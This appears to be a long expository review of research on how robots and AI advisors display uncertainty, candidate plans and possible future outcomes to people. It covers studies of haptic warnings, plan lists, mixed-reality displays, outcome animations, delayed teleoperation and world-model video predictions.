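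| What the belt did | Shortest time to collision, on average |
|---|---|
| Kept silent until the lane was known | 1.24 seconds |
| Passed on the uncertain warning | 2.59 seconds |
| Gave a precise warning from the start | 3.9 seconds |

The differences are large for such a small study, and both steps in the table are statistically significant. The earlier warning explains most of the gain. The driver closes on the slower vehicle at 40 km/h, or 11 metres a second, so a belt that first warns the driver at 33 metres gives three seconds' notice. The uncertain warning started when the time to collision fell below nine seconds, at a distance of 100 metres, which gave drivers about six more seconds to brake or change lanes.

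An early warning was useful here even when it didn't specify the vehicle's lane, because slowing down is safe whichever lane the vehicle is in. At the packing station, the pile for more testing provides a similar safe option. Uncertain information is most useful to someone who has an option with a tolerable outcome whatever the truth is.

The experiment doesn't show that displaying the doubt caused the improvement. Driessen would have needed to compare the belt with one that warned equally early without showing any doubt, for example by pointing at the more likely lane. The car in the experiment was also never wrong about whether a vehicle was there. Real sensors sometimes react to a shadow or a road sign, so reporting every weak detection would produce the kind of false alarms that people in the chemical plant experiments learned to ignore.

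Drivers valued the vague warning mainly when they couldn't see for themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its usefulness at 1.37 in the foggy tunnel, nearly the same as the 1.41 for precise warnings in fog. The rating fell to 0.16 in a third setting, where rain impaired the car's sensors but not the driver's view. Thirteen of the 14 drivers were men, and most had a technical education. Two drivers objected that nobody would drive at 120 km/h in such fog. One driver found the uncertain signal very intuitive, while another could never tell whether the belt was signaling uncertainty on purpose.

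### Does the reason for the doubt matter?

A robot arm could also report the reason for its uncertainty. It may have too little data on this type of box (epistemic uncertainty), or the outcome may vary by chance (aleatoric uncertainty). The robot experiments above don't compare the two, so the best evidence comes from studies of on-screen advice. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people estimated house prices with help from a simulated AI.

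Participants first made their own estimate, then saw the AI's price range and could revise their answer. The measure of reliance was the "weight of advice":

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If someone first says $300,000, sees an AI's range centred on $400,000 and changes the answer to $350,000, the weight given to the AI is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted the middle of its range.

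In the first experiment, 40 people learned that the AI's uncertainty came from gaps in its knowledge, and another 40 that it came from variation in the data. Both groups relied less on the AI as its range widened. For people whose first estimate lay outside the range, going from the narrowest range to the widest lowered the weight they gave the AI's estimate by about 0.44 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.08), so it is at most a hint that gaps in an AI's knowledge reduce people's reliance on it more than variation in the data does.

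In the second experiment, all 80 new participants saw the AI's range, and half also saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for the two kinds of uncertainty. Showing the separate ratings did not significantly change average reliance. Among people who saw them, the weight they gave the AI fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, people ignored the AI entirely in at least half of the answers. The two kinds of uncertainty again had similar effects at any given level.

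When uncertainty was high, seeing the two ratings did seem to make people reject the AI's estimate outright more often than seeing only the range. The difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) and just missed significance for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues present this result as exploratory and read it as a sign of more critical thinking, but two "very high" labels may also just look more alarming than one wide range.

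Treating the two kinds of doubt alike was a sensible strategy in this task. In the first experiment, the simulated AI's errors grew with the width of its range in the same way whatever the label said, and participants had to name a price immediately. Knowing the reason for the doubt becomes useful when someone can act to reduce it, such as by opening a box. Holstein and colleagues gave people no way to get more information, so their results don't show whether workers would use the distinction when they could act on it. The participants had also studied a tutorial and passed a test on the two terms, which is more training than most packing-line workers would get.

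### When the person is unsure too

A display of doubt is harder to use when the person doesn't already know the answer. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) studied this case in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, again with advice on a screen. They compared people who received only the AI's recommendations with people who also saw how uncertain the AI was. Seeing the uncertainty improved neither the joint results nor people's understanding of the AI.

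A third version added guidance on what people and the AI can each do. Participants who received it were significantly better at relying on their own judgment when that was the right choice, and joint results improved somewhat. Skill with numbers did not seem to explain who did well. The difficulty and type of case mattered more, which suggests that better training in reading percentages would not have been enough.

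Such guidance can help because people's confidence is often a poor measure of their accuracy, and they may not know which types of case they judge well. If the person's confidence and the machine's were both calibrated for every type of case, the guidance should be unnecessary, because their confidence would already reflect who is better at what and the pair could simply combine it.

Suppose the worker is 60% sure that a box is spoiled and the arm is 60% sure that it is sound. The two cancel out, and the display gives her no help. Now suppose the factory's records show that, when the foil is scratched, the arm is right 55% of the time and workers who weigh the box in their hands are right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds that this box is spoiled are

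3/1 × 9/11 = 27/11,

or a probability of 71%. A notice beside the screen saying "if the foil is scratched, go by the weight" would tell her most of what she needs. While the laboratory has room, she can still send the box for testing and avoid the question. She needs the notice on the days when it is full.

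## What happens when a robot shows the plans it is considering?

A notice about scratched foil helps the worker judge a single answer from the arm. For many tasks, though, the software compares several candidate plans before the arm moves. A candidate plan is a course of action that a robot is considering but has not committed to. If an engineer displays these plans on a screen, the worker can choose one instead of only accepting or rejecting the plan the software ranked highest.

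### What a planner holds

A planner is a program that takes a description of the situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for sequences of actions that reach the goal. It may rate each sequence by a measure such as the time it takes, or by the probability that it is the right one. These two ratings can favour different plans. For example, sweeping everything into the bin may be the quickest way to clear a workbench, but it is probably not what the person wants.

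Robots that run on vision-language-action models can sample several candidate movements from the same camera image and instruction by starting from different random numbers. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the software samples two candidates, predicts each one's chance of success, and has the robot carry out the one with the higher score. *PlanDiv* (2026) bases each candidate on a different plan, and compares these with candidates that share one plan and differ only by random noise. In both systems the software chooses, and no person sees the rejected candidates.

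Some plans also contain branches. For example, a construction robot might plan to check a passage for rubble, clear the rubble if there is any, and otherwise drive on. A person can choose between candidate plans, but the presence of rubble determines which branch the robot follows. A display that draws both alternative plans and branches within a plan as forks in a line should make clear which forks the person can decide.

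### How many plans to show

Suppose the worker tells the arm to clear the bench, on which several boxes are standing. The software holds four plans, each with a probability of being the one she meant:

- pack the boxes (55%)
- move them to the storage rack (25%)
- throw them away (12%)
- put them on a trolley beside the bench (8%)

If the arm carries out the first plan, it does the right thing in 55% of cases. If a screen shows the worker the first three plans, the right one is among them in 92% of cases. If the worker picks the right plan 90% of the time when it is shown, the pair succeeds in about 83% of cases (0.92 × 0.90).

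A longer list covers more cases but is harder to choose from. The accuracies in the third column below are invented to show what can happen.

| Plans shown | Right plan is among them | Worker picks it when it is there | Pair succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the arm carries it out) | 55% | no choice | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

With these numbers, showing three plans works best. The list of three beats the arm's own first choice as long as the worker picks correctly more than 60% of the time when the right plan is on the list (0.55 ÷ 0.92). A worker who picked at random would succeed only 31% of the time, compared with 55% for the arm alone.

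Letting a worker choose between plans can also lower the success rate when the robot is usually right. If the robot's first plan were right 95% of the time, a worker who picks correctly 90% of the time would lower the success rate to 90%. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found something similar with on-screen AI assistants rather than robots. Plans generally got worse when users helped with the planning, especially in tasks where the assistant's plan was already perfect. In one task where the original plan contained an error, users improved it.

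### What the list leaves out

With three plans on the screen, the pair fails in about 17 cases out of 100. In nine of them the worker picks the wrong plan. In the other eight she meant the trolley, which isn't among the three plans, so choosing carefully doesn't help. She would have to notice that none of them fits, realise that the arm can do something else, and have a way to tell it what she wants.

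A "none of these" button would let the worker reject all the plans shown. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) gives a similar choice to the model that assesses a robot's options, instructing it to choose "an option not listed here" if none fully meets the user's intent. If the worker pressed the button in three quarters of the trolley cases, six of the eight mistakes would become pauses in which she could explain what she wanted.

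Even a list of all four plans may be incomplete. Their probabilities add up to 100% only because the software calculates them as if one of the four must be right. If in one case out of ten she meant something the planner never generated, such as wiping the bench around the boxes, the combined probability of the three plans falls from 83% to 75%.

Ranking by probability also ignores the damage a wrong plan can do. The list of three includes the bin, which could destroy good pills, but not the trolley, which anybody can unload. If the engineers swapped the two, the list would cover 88% of cases instead of 92%, but that may well be worthwhile because nobody could then send pills to the bin by touching the wrong line.

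When a robot lists the plans it is considering, near-duplicates waste space. Three plans for packing the same box that differ only in the angle of the robot's elbow give the worker no real choice. *Communicating Agent Intentions for Human-Agent Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2023) uses a program that measures how much the possible runs of a plan differ, groups similar runs and shows the most typical run of each group. A robot could use a similar method to avoid listing near-duplicate plans.

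The order of the list can also influence the choice. Suppose half the workers touch the top line without reading further, and the other half choose as carefully as before. The first half then succeed 55% of the time and the second half 83%, for an average of 69%. Wording can also influence the choice, since "free up the bench" sounds more attractive than "throw the boxes away" even if the arm would do the same thing.

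Designers also have to choose the order in which a robot lists the steps of a plan. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) compared three orders in a simulated warehouse, one of them designed to be informative. People tried to guess which of three goals the robot had as it listed its actions, which tested how well each order conveyed the goal. The study did not test how much the order in which plans are listed affects which one people choose, and the size of that effect for robot plans is still a guess.

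### Can people judge a plan from a picture?

The worker can only choose well if she can tell from the display what a plan would do. In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) tested this with 32 people and 14 arm movements over a table covered in blocks. Half of the movements hit a block. Participants first watched the real arm move without a display and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

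They then judged the same movements from pictures, while the arm stood still. A computer screen showed a model of the robot with a trail of its future positions. A mixed-reality headset drew the same trail over the real table, so people could walk around it. Half the participants used the screen first, and the other half used the headset first.

| Display | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (d′) | Time per movement |
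|---|---|---|---|
| None (the arm moved) | 60% | 0.79 | not comparable |
| Screen | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 seconds |
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 seconds |

Guessing would have given 50%. The headset was significantly better than either alternative, but the screen was not significantly better than no display, even though people had already practised on the same movements. Many found it cumbersome to move the view with a mouse, and they rated the screen as less usable than just watching the arm. A drawing of the plan therefore helped most when people saw it in place, among the objects that the arm might hit.

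The headset cut the time by 38%. An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), reports a 62% reduction, but 62% is the share of the time that remained (12.0 ÷ 19.4).

This experiment comes closest to measuring a decision of all the display experiments in this section, because a supervisor who approves plans has to make the same judgement. But participants faced no penalty for mistakes, and collisions would be rarer in most workplaces. Suppose one plan in ten would hit something, and a supervisor with a headset is right 76% of the time about both safe and unsafe plans. Out of 100 plans, she approves about 71, of which two or three end in a collision. The collision rate falls from 10% of all plans to about 3% of approved plans, but she also rejects about 22 safe plans.

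With the headset system, a person can reject a plan and ask for another. The planner works partly at random, so the next plan will almost certainly be different. The experiment used recorded movements and didn't test this feature. Asking for another plan amounts to seeing candidate plans one after another, which can save effort. If the arm offered the worker up to three of its bench plans, starting with the most probable, and she always recognised the right one, she would look at 1.65 plans on average and still succeed in 92% of cases.

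But a plan may look good enough when she can't compare it with a better one. If she had a 30% chance of approving each wrong plan, the success rate would drop to 78%, below the 83% for the list of three.

### When the plan branches

A branching plan soon becomes too large to show in full. Ten yes-or-no checks can lead to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs, and ten examples cover about 1% of them. After the robot has made eight of the checks, only four runs are left, and two examples cover half of them. Showing a few examples at a time as the work goes on may therefore be better.

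Porteous and colleagues tested this idea for shipbuilding, where robots may have to work in places that are hard for people to reach. Their planner starts with an "optimistic" plan, which assumes a convenient result for each check, and adds branches for the other results. The finished tree for their test problem had hundreds of steps. In the experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot that built walls and cleared rubble on its way. The video stopped at four points where the robot found something that the optimistic plan had not assumed, and people had to predict what it would do next.

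| What people saw | Confidence in their answer (0 to 5) | Right about the next action |
|---|---|---|
| The optimistic plan only | 2.3 | 62.5% |
| The whole tree, then ten varied runs before the start | 3.8 | 61.1% |
| The whole tree, then two varied runs before the start and at each surprise | 2.6 | 75.0% |

People who saw ten runs in advance were by far the most confident and felt best informed, but they were no more accurate than people who saw only the optimistic plan. A designer who chose a display based on how sure users felt would have ended up with the one that had the lowest accuracy.

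The study is too small to establish that spreading out the examples helps. It reports 24 participants, but its averages fit groups of ten, nine and eight, or 27 in total. If those were the group sizes, people who saw the examples spread out gave 24 right answers out of 32, and people who saw them all in advance gave 22 out of 36. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the paper reports no significance test. The gap in confidence is much larger.

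Porteous and colleagues want such displays to help people decide when to take control and when to leave the work to the robot. Their participants only predicted the next action and could not take over. The experiment therefore measured understanding and left open whether people who understand the plan better would step in at better moments.

### How much should a proposal settle?

A display can also leave out details for the person to fill in. If a robot and a person search a park for a lost phone, the robot can propose an exact route for each of them, or only say who covers which area. Dalmasso, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Preferences in Human-Robot Navigation Plan Proposal Representation*, asked 161 people online which kind of proposal they preferred. Each participant saw one proposal as paths on a map, one as coloured areas, and one as a written sentence they had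 to imagine the robot saying. One proposal divided the work equally, one gave the robot less to do than the person, and one gave it more.

People who imagined taking part in the search preferred areas to paths, and paths to speech. People who imagined supervising two robots from home also ranked speech last, but had no clear preference between areas and paths. Dalmasso and colleagues suggest that a path may feel too restrictive to someone who has to walk it, which would fit this difference, though they did not test the explanation.

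A labelling error may have slightly exaggerated the preference, because too many people saw a version that paired the coloured areas with the most generous plan and the spoken sentence with the most selfish one. However, the order of preference was the same in the other search scenario, which the error did not affect. The low rank of speech is less certain because it may depend on the wording, and some participants had trouble following the spatial descriptions.

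Participants could not accept, refuse or change a proposal, although Dalmasso and colleagues present the work as a study of negotiation. Nor did anyone search for a phone, so the survey shows what people like to receive but not whether a team with coloured areas finds the phone sooner. A robot with good information about where the phone fell might do better to propose an exact path, even if people like it less.

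### Trust in a plan that nobody can change

A passenger in an automated car may see its planned path without being able to influence it. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied such displays at Ulm University using online videos. The first study compared 12 ways of drawing the car's path and the expected paths of other vehicles. The designs used lines, double lines or cones, and some changed colour or faded to show that the prediction was less certain further ahead. Among 280 people, none of the 12 designs led to significantly different trust, perceived safety or mental workload than a video without paths.

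For the second study, 238 people watched almost seven minutes of a real drive. About half saw the car's planned path, and about half saw the predicted paths of other vehicles, in all four combinations. Each path changed from blue to red as it became less certain. People who saw the car's own path reported more trust, averaging 3.71 on a five-point scale compared with 3.41 for the others. According to the paper's abstract, seeing the other vehicles' paths also made people feel safer, but the results section reports no significant difference.

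People also rated the driving higher when they saw the predicted paths. On a seven-point scale, they rated the car's steering at 5.93 with the paths and 5.51 without them, and its braking and acceleration at 5.67 with the paths and 5.24 without them. The drive was the same in every version. A member of the research team had driven the car, and the software calculated the paths afterwards.

More trust is an improvement only if the car deserves it. To test whether the display helps people trust a car to the right degree, researchers would have to show it with both good and bad software and see whether trust differs. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this, and their videos used only one system. One passenger doubted whether the car could cope on seeing the red end of the path. That doubt could be a useful warning or a needless worry, depending on how good the software is.

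The display also left out most of what the software had predicted. For each vehicle, the network calculated six possible paths for the next three seconds and gave each a probability. To avoid clutter, the video showed only the most likely one. Suppose a car ahead has a 40% chance of going straight on, a 35% chance of turning right and a 25% chance of doing something else. The passenger sees one line straight ahead. She can tell from its colour that the prediction gets less certain with distance, but not that a right turn is almost as likely.

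### Robots that write their plans in words

Language models have made it easy to generate plans that people can read. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) notes that a planner based on a language model can offer users several plans to choose from, which traditional planners don't support. In the paper's experiment, which involved no robot, people judged whether generated plans were correct. Explanations from the language model made their judgements more accurate but hardly changed their trust, so measuring trust alone would have missed the benefit of the explanations.

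Recent robot systems mostly have people correct a single plan. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), a robot derives a plan from video of a person doing a task, such as cleaning a tray with a sponge. Users then ask for changes in ordinary language, and a language model rewrites the plan. The study recorded how many rounds of changes each user needed and how satisfied they were, and users were satisfied in most cases.

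*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulation in which people can check the plan before the robot moves. A user types a request such as "clean up the table", and a language model turns it into a list of steps for two robot arms. The simulation includes physics, so the user can see whether a bowl dropped near the edge of a bin would fall in. The user can then change a step, reword the request or go back to an earlier version.

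In one study, 35 people each used the full system, a version that showed only the main steps and didn't let them edit those steps, and a version that showed no plan. The full system gave people a greater sense of control and made the robot more transparent to them. As with the car, these impressions don't show that the results were better, because a user who feels in control may still approve a plan that knocks over a glass.

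The software also repairs some plans before the user sees them. For example, if an arm would hit an object, the software raises the arm's path. Users then don't have to spot routine errors, but they also don't learn how often the language model makes them, so they may think the model is more reliable than it is.

Schroder and colleagues let people return to earlier versions of a plan, but the model writes a new version only when the user asks for changes. A user who likes the first plan never learns that the model might have written a better one. The sampling systems have the opposite limitation. *PlanDiv*, for example, produces several candidates at every decision, but no person chooses among them. Researchers could test whether a person should choose by giving the same robot the same candidates and comparing how often it does the right thing when the software chooses, when a person approves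 the top plan, and when a person picks from three.

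## What happens when a robot shows outcomes that might follow?

Each of the arm's candidate plans can lead to several outcomes. If the arm stacks four boxes on the trolley, the stack may hold, or it may fall when somebody pushes the trolley away. The worker can reject the plan, but if she accepts it, she can't choose which outcome follows. A hypothetical outcome is one possible future drawn from the robot's predictions and shown as a concrete example, such as a short clip of the top box sliding off.

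Most of the evidence on how people read examples of possible outcomes comes from charts. Robots that can generate realistic clips of what might happen to them next are recent, and researchers have hardly begun to test them on people.

### Judging odds by counting

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested the idea on 288 people online. Their charts showed how much of a chemical was in vials of sea water. One group saw error bars, which marked the range containing 95% of the vials. Another saw violin plots, shapes that are wider at the more common values. The third saw a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation in which each frame shows one vial for 0.4 seconds. When the charts compared two chemicals, A and B, each frame had two lines, and viewers could count how often B's line was higher.

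Participants estimated how many vials in 100 contained more B than A. The table gives their average error in percentage points.

| Right answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| 85% (A and B rise and fall together) | 10 | about 60 | about 60 |

People did far better with the animation, partly because they read the static charts so badly. Answering "50" every time would have produced errors of 9, 26, 46 and 35 points, which in every row is about the same as or smaller than the average error with either static chart. Many people answered below 50% even though B's average was visibly higher. Hullman and colleagues suspected a fault in their instructions but found none.

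The animation had no general advantage for questions about a single chemical. When the amounts varied widely, people who watched it misjudged the average by 9.6 parts per million. The error was 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which included a line at the average. So a manager who wants to know how long the arm usually takes to pack a box should see the average rather than a series of examples.

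Hullman and colleagues also left out a chart of the difference between B and A, which would have made the comparison easy. They point out that the simplest way to answer a specific question is to show the answer. If the worker only wants to know whether the stack will fall, "30%" is enough. Example clips are more useful when the designer can't predict what the worker will want to know, because they also show which box falls and where it lands.

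Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, tried a task closer to a real decision, again with charts. Fifty participants played a newspaper editor deciding whether a year of job figures came from a growing market or a flat one. Next to the figures, they saw what each kind of market could produce, either as error bars or as an animation of possible years. Each participant used both displays. With the animation, they could reach about 75% accuracy when the odds in favour of the right answer were about five times smaller than with error bars.

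Error bars are a weak comparison, so a second experiment compared the animation with a still picture of 50 possible years drawn as overlapping lines. People did better with the animation at 0.4 seconds per frame, but not reliably at 0.1 seconds. Most people performed about equally well with every display, and the difference came largely from a minority who did very badly, mostly with the still picture. For many workers, a still picture of all the sampled outcomes might work as well as an animation.

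### How many examples are enough?

A person who judges a probability by counting examples gets only an estimate. If an outcome has probability p and the person sees n random examples, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If the stack falls in 7 of 10 clips, the estimated chance of a fall is 70%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 35 falls in 50 clips, the estimate is still 70%, but the standard error is about 6 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many clips.

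People in the experiment by Hullman and colleagues typically watched 89 frames per chart, which took about 36 seconds at 0.4 seconds per frame. At that rate, 10 frames take 4 seconds and 50 take 20 seconds. A clip of a falling stack would need more than 0.4 seconds, and the worker may have only a few seconds for each decision.

Watching more frames removes only part of the error. When B was higher in 96% of the vials, someone who saw 89 frames and counted perfectly would have been off by less than 2 percentage points on average. People were off by 9, so most of their error came from how they watched or counted. Hullman and colleagues also found no significant link between the number of frames people saw and their accuracy.

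### What separate bands hide

Examples can also show how two uncertain quantities are linked. Suppose a pedestrian will reach a crossing in 4 to 8 seconds, and a robot cart watches the pedestrian and always arrives two seconds later, in 6 to 10 seconds. A display that draws each range as a band shows an overlap between 6 and 8 seconds, which looks dangerous. Three sampled futures might show the pedestrian and cart arriving after 4 and 6 seconds, 5.5 and 7.5 seconds, and 8 and 10 seconds, with no collision in any of them.

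The bands are correct, but they don't show how the two arrival times are related. Someone who treated the times as unrelated, with every moment in each band equally likely, would calculate a 25% chance that the cart and the pedestrian arrive within a second of each other, when the true chance is zero.

The last row of the table above is such a case. Hullman and colleagues kept the spreads and the gap between the averages the same as in the first row, but made A and B rise and fall together, so the correct answer rose from 59% to 85%. The error bars looked the same in both cases except for their vertical position, so nobody could have worked out the difference from them.

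Sampled futures preserve the link between the pedestrian's and the cart's arrival times only if the software draws both times from the same future. If it predicts the two separately and then pairs the results at random, some clips will show collisions that can't happen.

### Cones of uncertainty

Maps can show uncertainty about a position as a circle or a cone. *Where Are You*, a study of location displays, describes the blue circle around a phone's position and the cone in a hurricane forecast as two-dimensional error bars.

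People seem to need help with this kind of prediction. In *Overconfidence in Projecting Uncertain Spatial Trajectories*, Herdener, Wickens and colleagues (2016) studied how people predict uncertain paths, such as those of ships and hurricanes. Participants greatly underestimated how widely the possible positions would spread. Those who were better at predicting the average position were no better at judging the spread.

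A shaded cone helps while it is visible. In *Effect of Visualization on Spatial Trajectory Prediction under Uncertainty* (Pugh, Wickens and colleagues, 2017), people who saw the cone predicted the average position more accurately than people who didn't. When the researchers removed it, those who had used it did worse than those who never had, and kept no advantage in judging the spread. *Effect of Visualization Training on Uncertain Spatial Trajectory Predictions* (Pugh, Wickens and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern for a linear and a nonlinear display.

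None of these experiments involved a robot. If the result carries over, a worker whose headset has always drawn a cone around the robot arm's path may predict the arm's movements worse than her colleagues when the headset's battery runs out. Occasionally removing the cone during training would show whether she depends on it.

### Steering a robot with a delay

*Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Hasselt University in Belgium that tested a cone with 24 beginners driving a simulated wheeled robot across a moonlike landscape. They saw the effect of each key press 2.56 seconds later, the shortest possible round-trip delay between the Earth and the Moon. People steering with such a delay often make a move, wait to see the result, and then make the next.

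Cardinaels and colleagues say the delay leaves the operator unsure when a command will take effect, where it will take the robot, and how the ground will alter the result. They designed one display for each doubt and compared all three with the delayed video alone.

- The timing display had a timeline for each arrow key. A green block moved along it for 2.56 seconds after a key press and reached the end when the effect became visible.
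- The path display drew lines on the video for the robot's wheels and centre. They showed where the commands already given would take it on perfect ground.
- The cone display drew the same central path, with edges that marked the largest possible deviation.

The path follows from the speeds of the left and right wheels, v_L and v_R, and the distance d between them:

forward speed = (v_L + v_R)/2  and  turning rate = (v_R − v_L)/d.

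For the cone, the software put the most extreme wheel speeds that slipping, slopes and motor faults could cause into the same formulas.

Each participant used all four versions, in varying order, and had up to 300 seconds to reach a target. In the table, a long pause is one that lasted at least 2.56 seconds, which is enough time to wait for the result of a command.

| Display | Average time | Runs that timed out | Long pauses (median) | Mental demand (0 to 20) |
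|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 199 s | 2 of 24 | 5 | 13.2 |
| Timing | 204 s | 4 of 24 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| Path | 138 s | 0 of 24 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Cone | 185 s | 2 of 24 | 1 | 9.3 |

People were significantly faster with the path display than with each of the others. The cone made the task feel easier than the video alone did, but didn't make people significantly faster. The timing display brought no measurable benefit. Several participants described having to work out a position from its information, and one found it distracting.

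Fewer pauses explain only part of the time saved. Cardinaels and colleagues estimate that each long pause added about 4 seconds to a run. People made about four fewer long pauses per run with the path than with the video alone, which accounts for roughly 16 of the 60 seconds saved. They probably also chose better commands between pauses.

The most successful display showed a single predicted outcome, calculated for ideal ground, with no indication of uncertainty. It therefore removed one of the operator's doubts without expressing any of the robot's. Like the planned paths that passengers saw in the driving videos, it showed where the vehicle was meant to go, but the operators could change where it went.

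Showing a range of outcomes may still help with steering. The cone's edges marked the worst case and did not show what was likely. If six disturbances each reached their limit one time in ten, independently, all six would do so together once in a million times. A cone that allows for this may be so wide that it is hard to steer by, and one participant watched only its middle. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) warn that charts emphasising the average can similarly lead people to overlook the uncertainty.

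The task was also a weak test of the cone's usefulness. Cliffs and other boundaries kept the robot on its route, and Cardinaels and colleagues measured speed but not accuracy. One participant noticed that the cone showed whether the robot might hit a rock. If hitting a rock had ended the run, that information might have been worth some extra time.

The experiment did not include a display of sampled paths. Ten thin lines, each calculated with a different random disturbance, would show that most possible paths stay close to the centre but a few stray from it. Cardinaels and colleagues suggest another approach, keeping the single path but shortening it when the prediction becomes less reliable. The operator could steer by this line and judge from its length how far ahead to trust it.

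### Futures from a world model

The rover's path came from two short formulas. Newer robots can predict much more of the scene with a world model, a program that has learned how a robot and its surroundings change when the robot acts. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, counts a program as a world model only if its predictions are useful for deciding what to do, so generating plausible video isn't enough. In some of these robots, a video model first generates a possible future and a second program works out the movements that would produce it, as *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) explains. Other robots generate the video and the movements together.

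The robot software in *GreenWAM* (2026) works in the second way. Its developers ran it on 50 simulated tasks and compared the video it predicted for each short stretch of movement with what happened. They reviewed 20 failures in familiar scenes, and in 19 of them the video had correctly shown the failure. In one of those 19, the video showed blocks stacked in the wrong order, and the robot then stacked them that way. A person who watched the video beforehand might have stopped the robot.

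In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting or table heights, 13 of the 20 reviewed failures came from misreading the scene. In some of these, the predicted video showed something that didn't happen. The robot succeeded in 85% of the attempts with the most accurate video but only 27% of those with the least accurate, so an operator would get the worst predictions when the robot most needed supervision.

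No operator watched the videos in advance. The review also covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often the video looks like a failure before a successful attempt. If this is common, people may learn to ignore the warnings, as they did with false alarms in the chemical plant experiments. Because each video covers only a short stretch of movement, a warning could also come too late to act on.

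Many world models also show success where the robot would fail. In one *MiraBench* (2026) example, the instruction stated that a humanoid robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed the robot lifting it cleanly. According to the paper, such models tend to generate success because they learn mostly from successful attempts.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this optimism and tried to reduce it. The researchers altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. In simulation, one released world model scored 79% of 484 such failures as more like a success than a failure. Retraining it on the altered attempts reduced this to 30%, and the average across four retrained models was 38%. The researchers also tested predictions for a real arm picking up a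 cup, comparing the predicted images with images of a real success and a real failure. When a model was trained only on successful demonstrations, its prediction for a failing movement was closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases. When the training included failures, this fell to 10 cases with one model and 12 with another.

A less optimistic model isn't necessarily a better one. On one group of simulated tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored about 99% of successful attempts as failures, so it could hardly distinguish the two. Even where retraining worked best, the share of successful attempts scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

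Showing a worker more clips doesn't correct for an optimistic model. Suppose the trolley plan fails 30% of the time, and the model shows nine in ten failures as successes, as the cup model did before it learned from failures. If it always shows real successes correctly, only 3% of its clips contain a failure. A worker who watches ten clips will see no failures 74% of the time, whereas with an accurate model this would happen 3% of the time. Watching a thousand clips would bring her estimate of the failure rate close to 3%, still far below the true 30%.

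Some world models do predict overall success rates fairly well. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained one on a robot's unsupervised play, and the model's predicted success rates correlated at 0.88 with real ones across a range of robot control programs. In *DreamTrue* (2026), further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, mainly in cases where earlier videos had shown grasps succeeding that failed in reality. But *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that all of them, including the one that best matched success rates, were weak at predicting the stage at which a robot fails. A model might therefore show failures in the right share of clips but get their causes wrong. A worker who sees boxes slip from the gripper in the clips would then watch the gripper, even if the real problem is the trolley.

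Software could mark the less reliable parts of a predicted video clip. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a second model to score the reliability of each group of eight predicted frames, because errors build up as a prediction gets longer. It uses the scores to train robots, but a display could also use them to fade or cut off a clip where it becomes unreliable.

Work on showing generated video to people has started with remote driving. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests how well ready-made video models make up for the delay in an operator's view. It is not yet clear whether operators make better decisions with several generated futures than with one.

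### Can one clip make an unlikely accident seem likely?

A realistic clip of pills spilling across the floor might affect a worker more than the spill's probability justifies. The number of clips that show a spill can also mislead her. If a spill has a 2% chance, ten random clips will leave it out 82% of the time. In another 17% of cases, exactly one clip will show it, which looks like a 10% chance.

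The chart experiment gives some evidence on rare outcomes. For one question, only 5% of the vials lay beyond a marked value. About half the time, the mark was on the other side and the right answer was 95%. People who watched the animation were off by 14 points on average, compared with 21 for error bars and 35 for violin plots. An estimate of a 5% chance can't be more than 5 points too low, so most of the error must have come from people who overestimated the rare result. The animation thus seems to have led to less overestimation than the static charts did, although a few people who misread the question could account for much of the error in any group.

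Those frames contained only a plain line on a scale. A generated clip adds a floor, a box and scattered pills, all drawn in the same detail whether the accident is likely or not. We can't tell from the chart results how much difference this added detail makes. To find out, researchers could show people the same 50 outcomes as realistic video and as simple line drawings, and compare their estimates and decisions.

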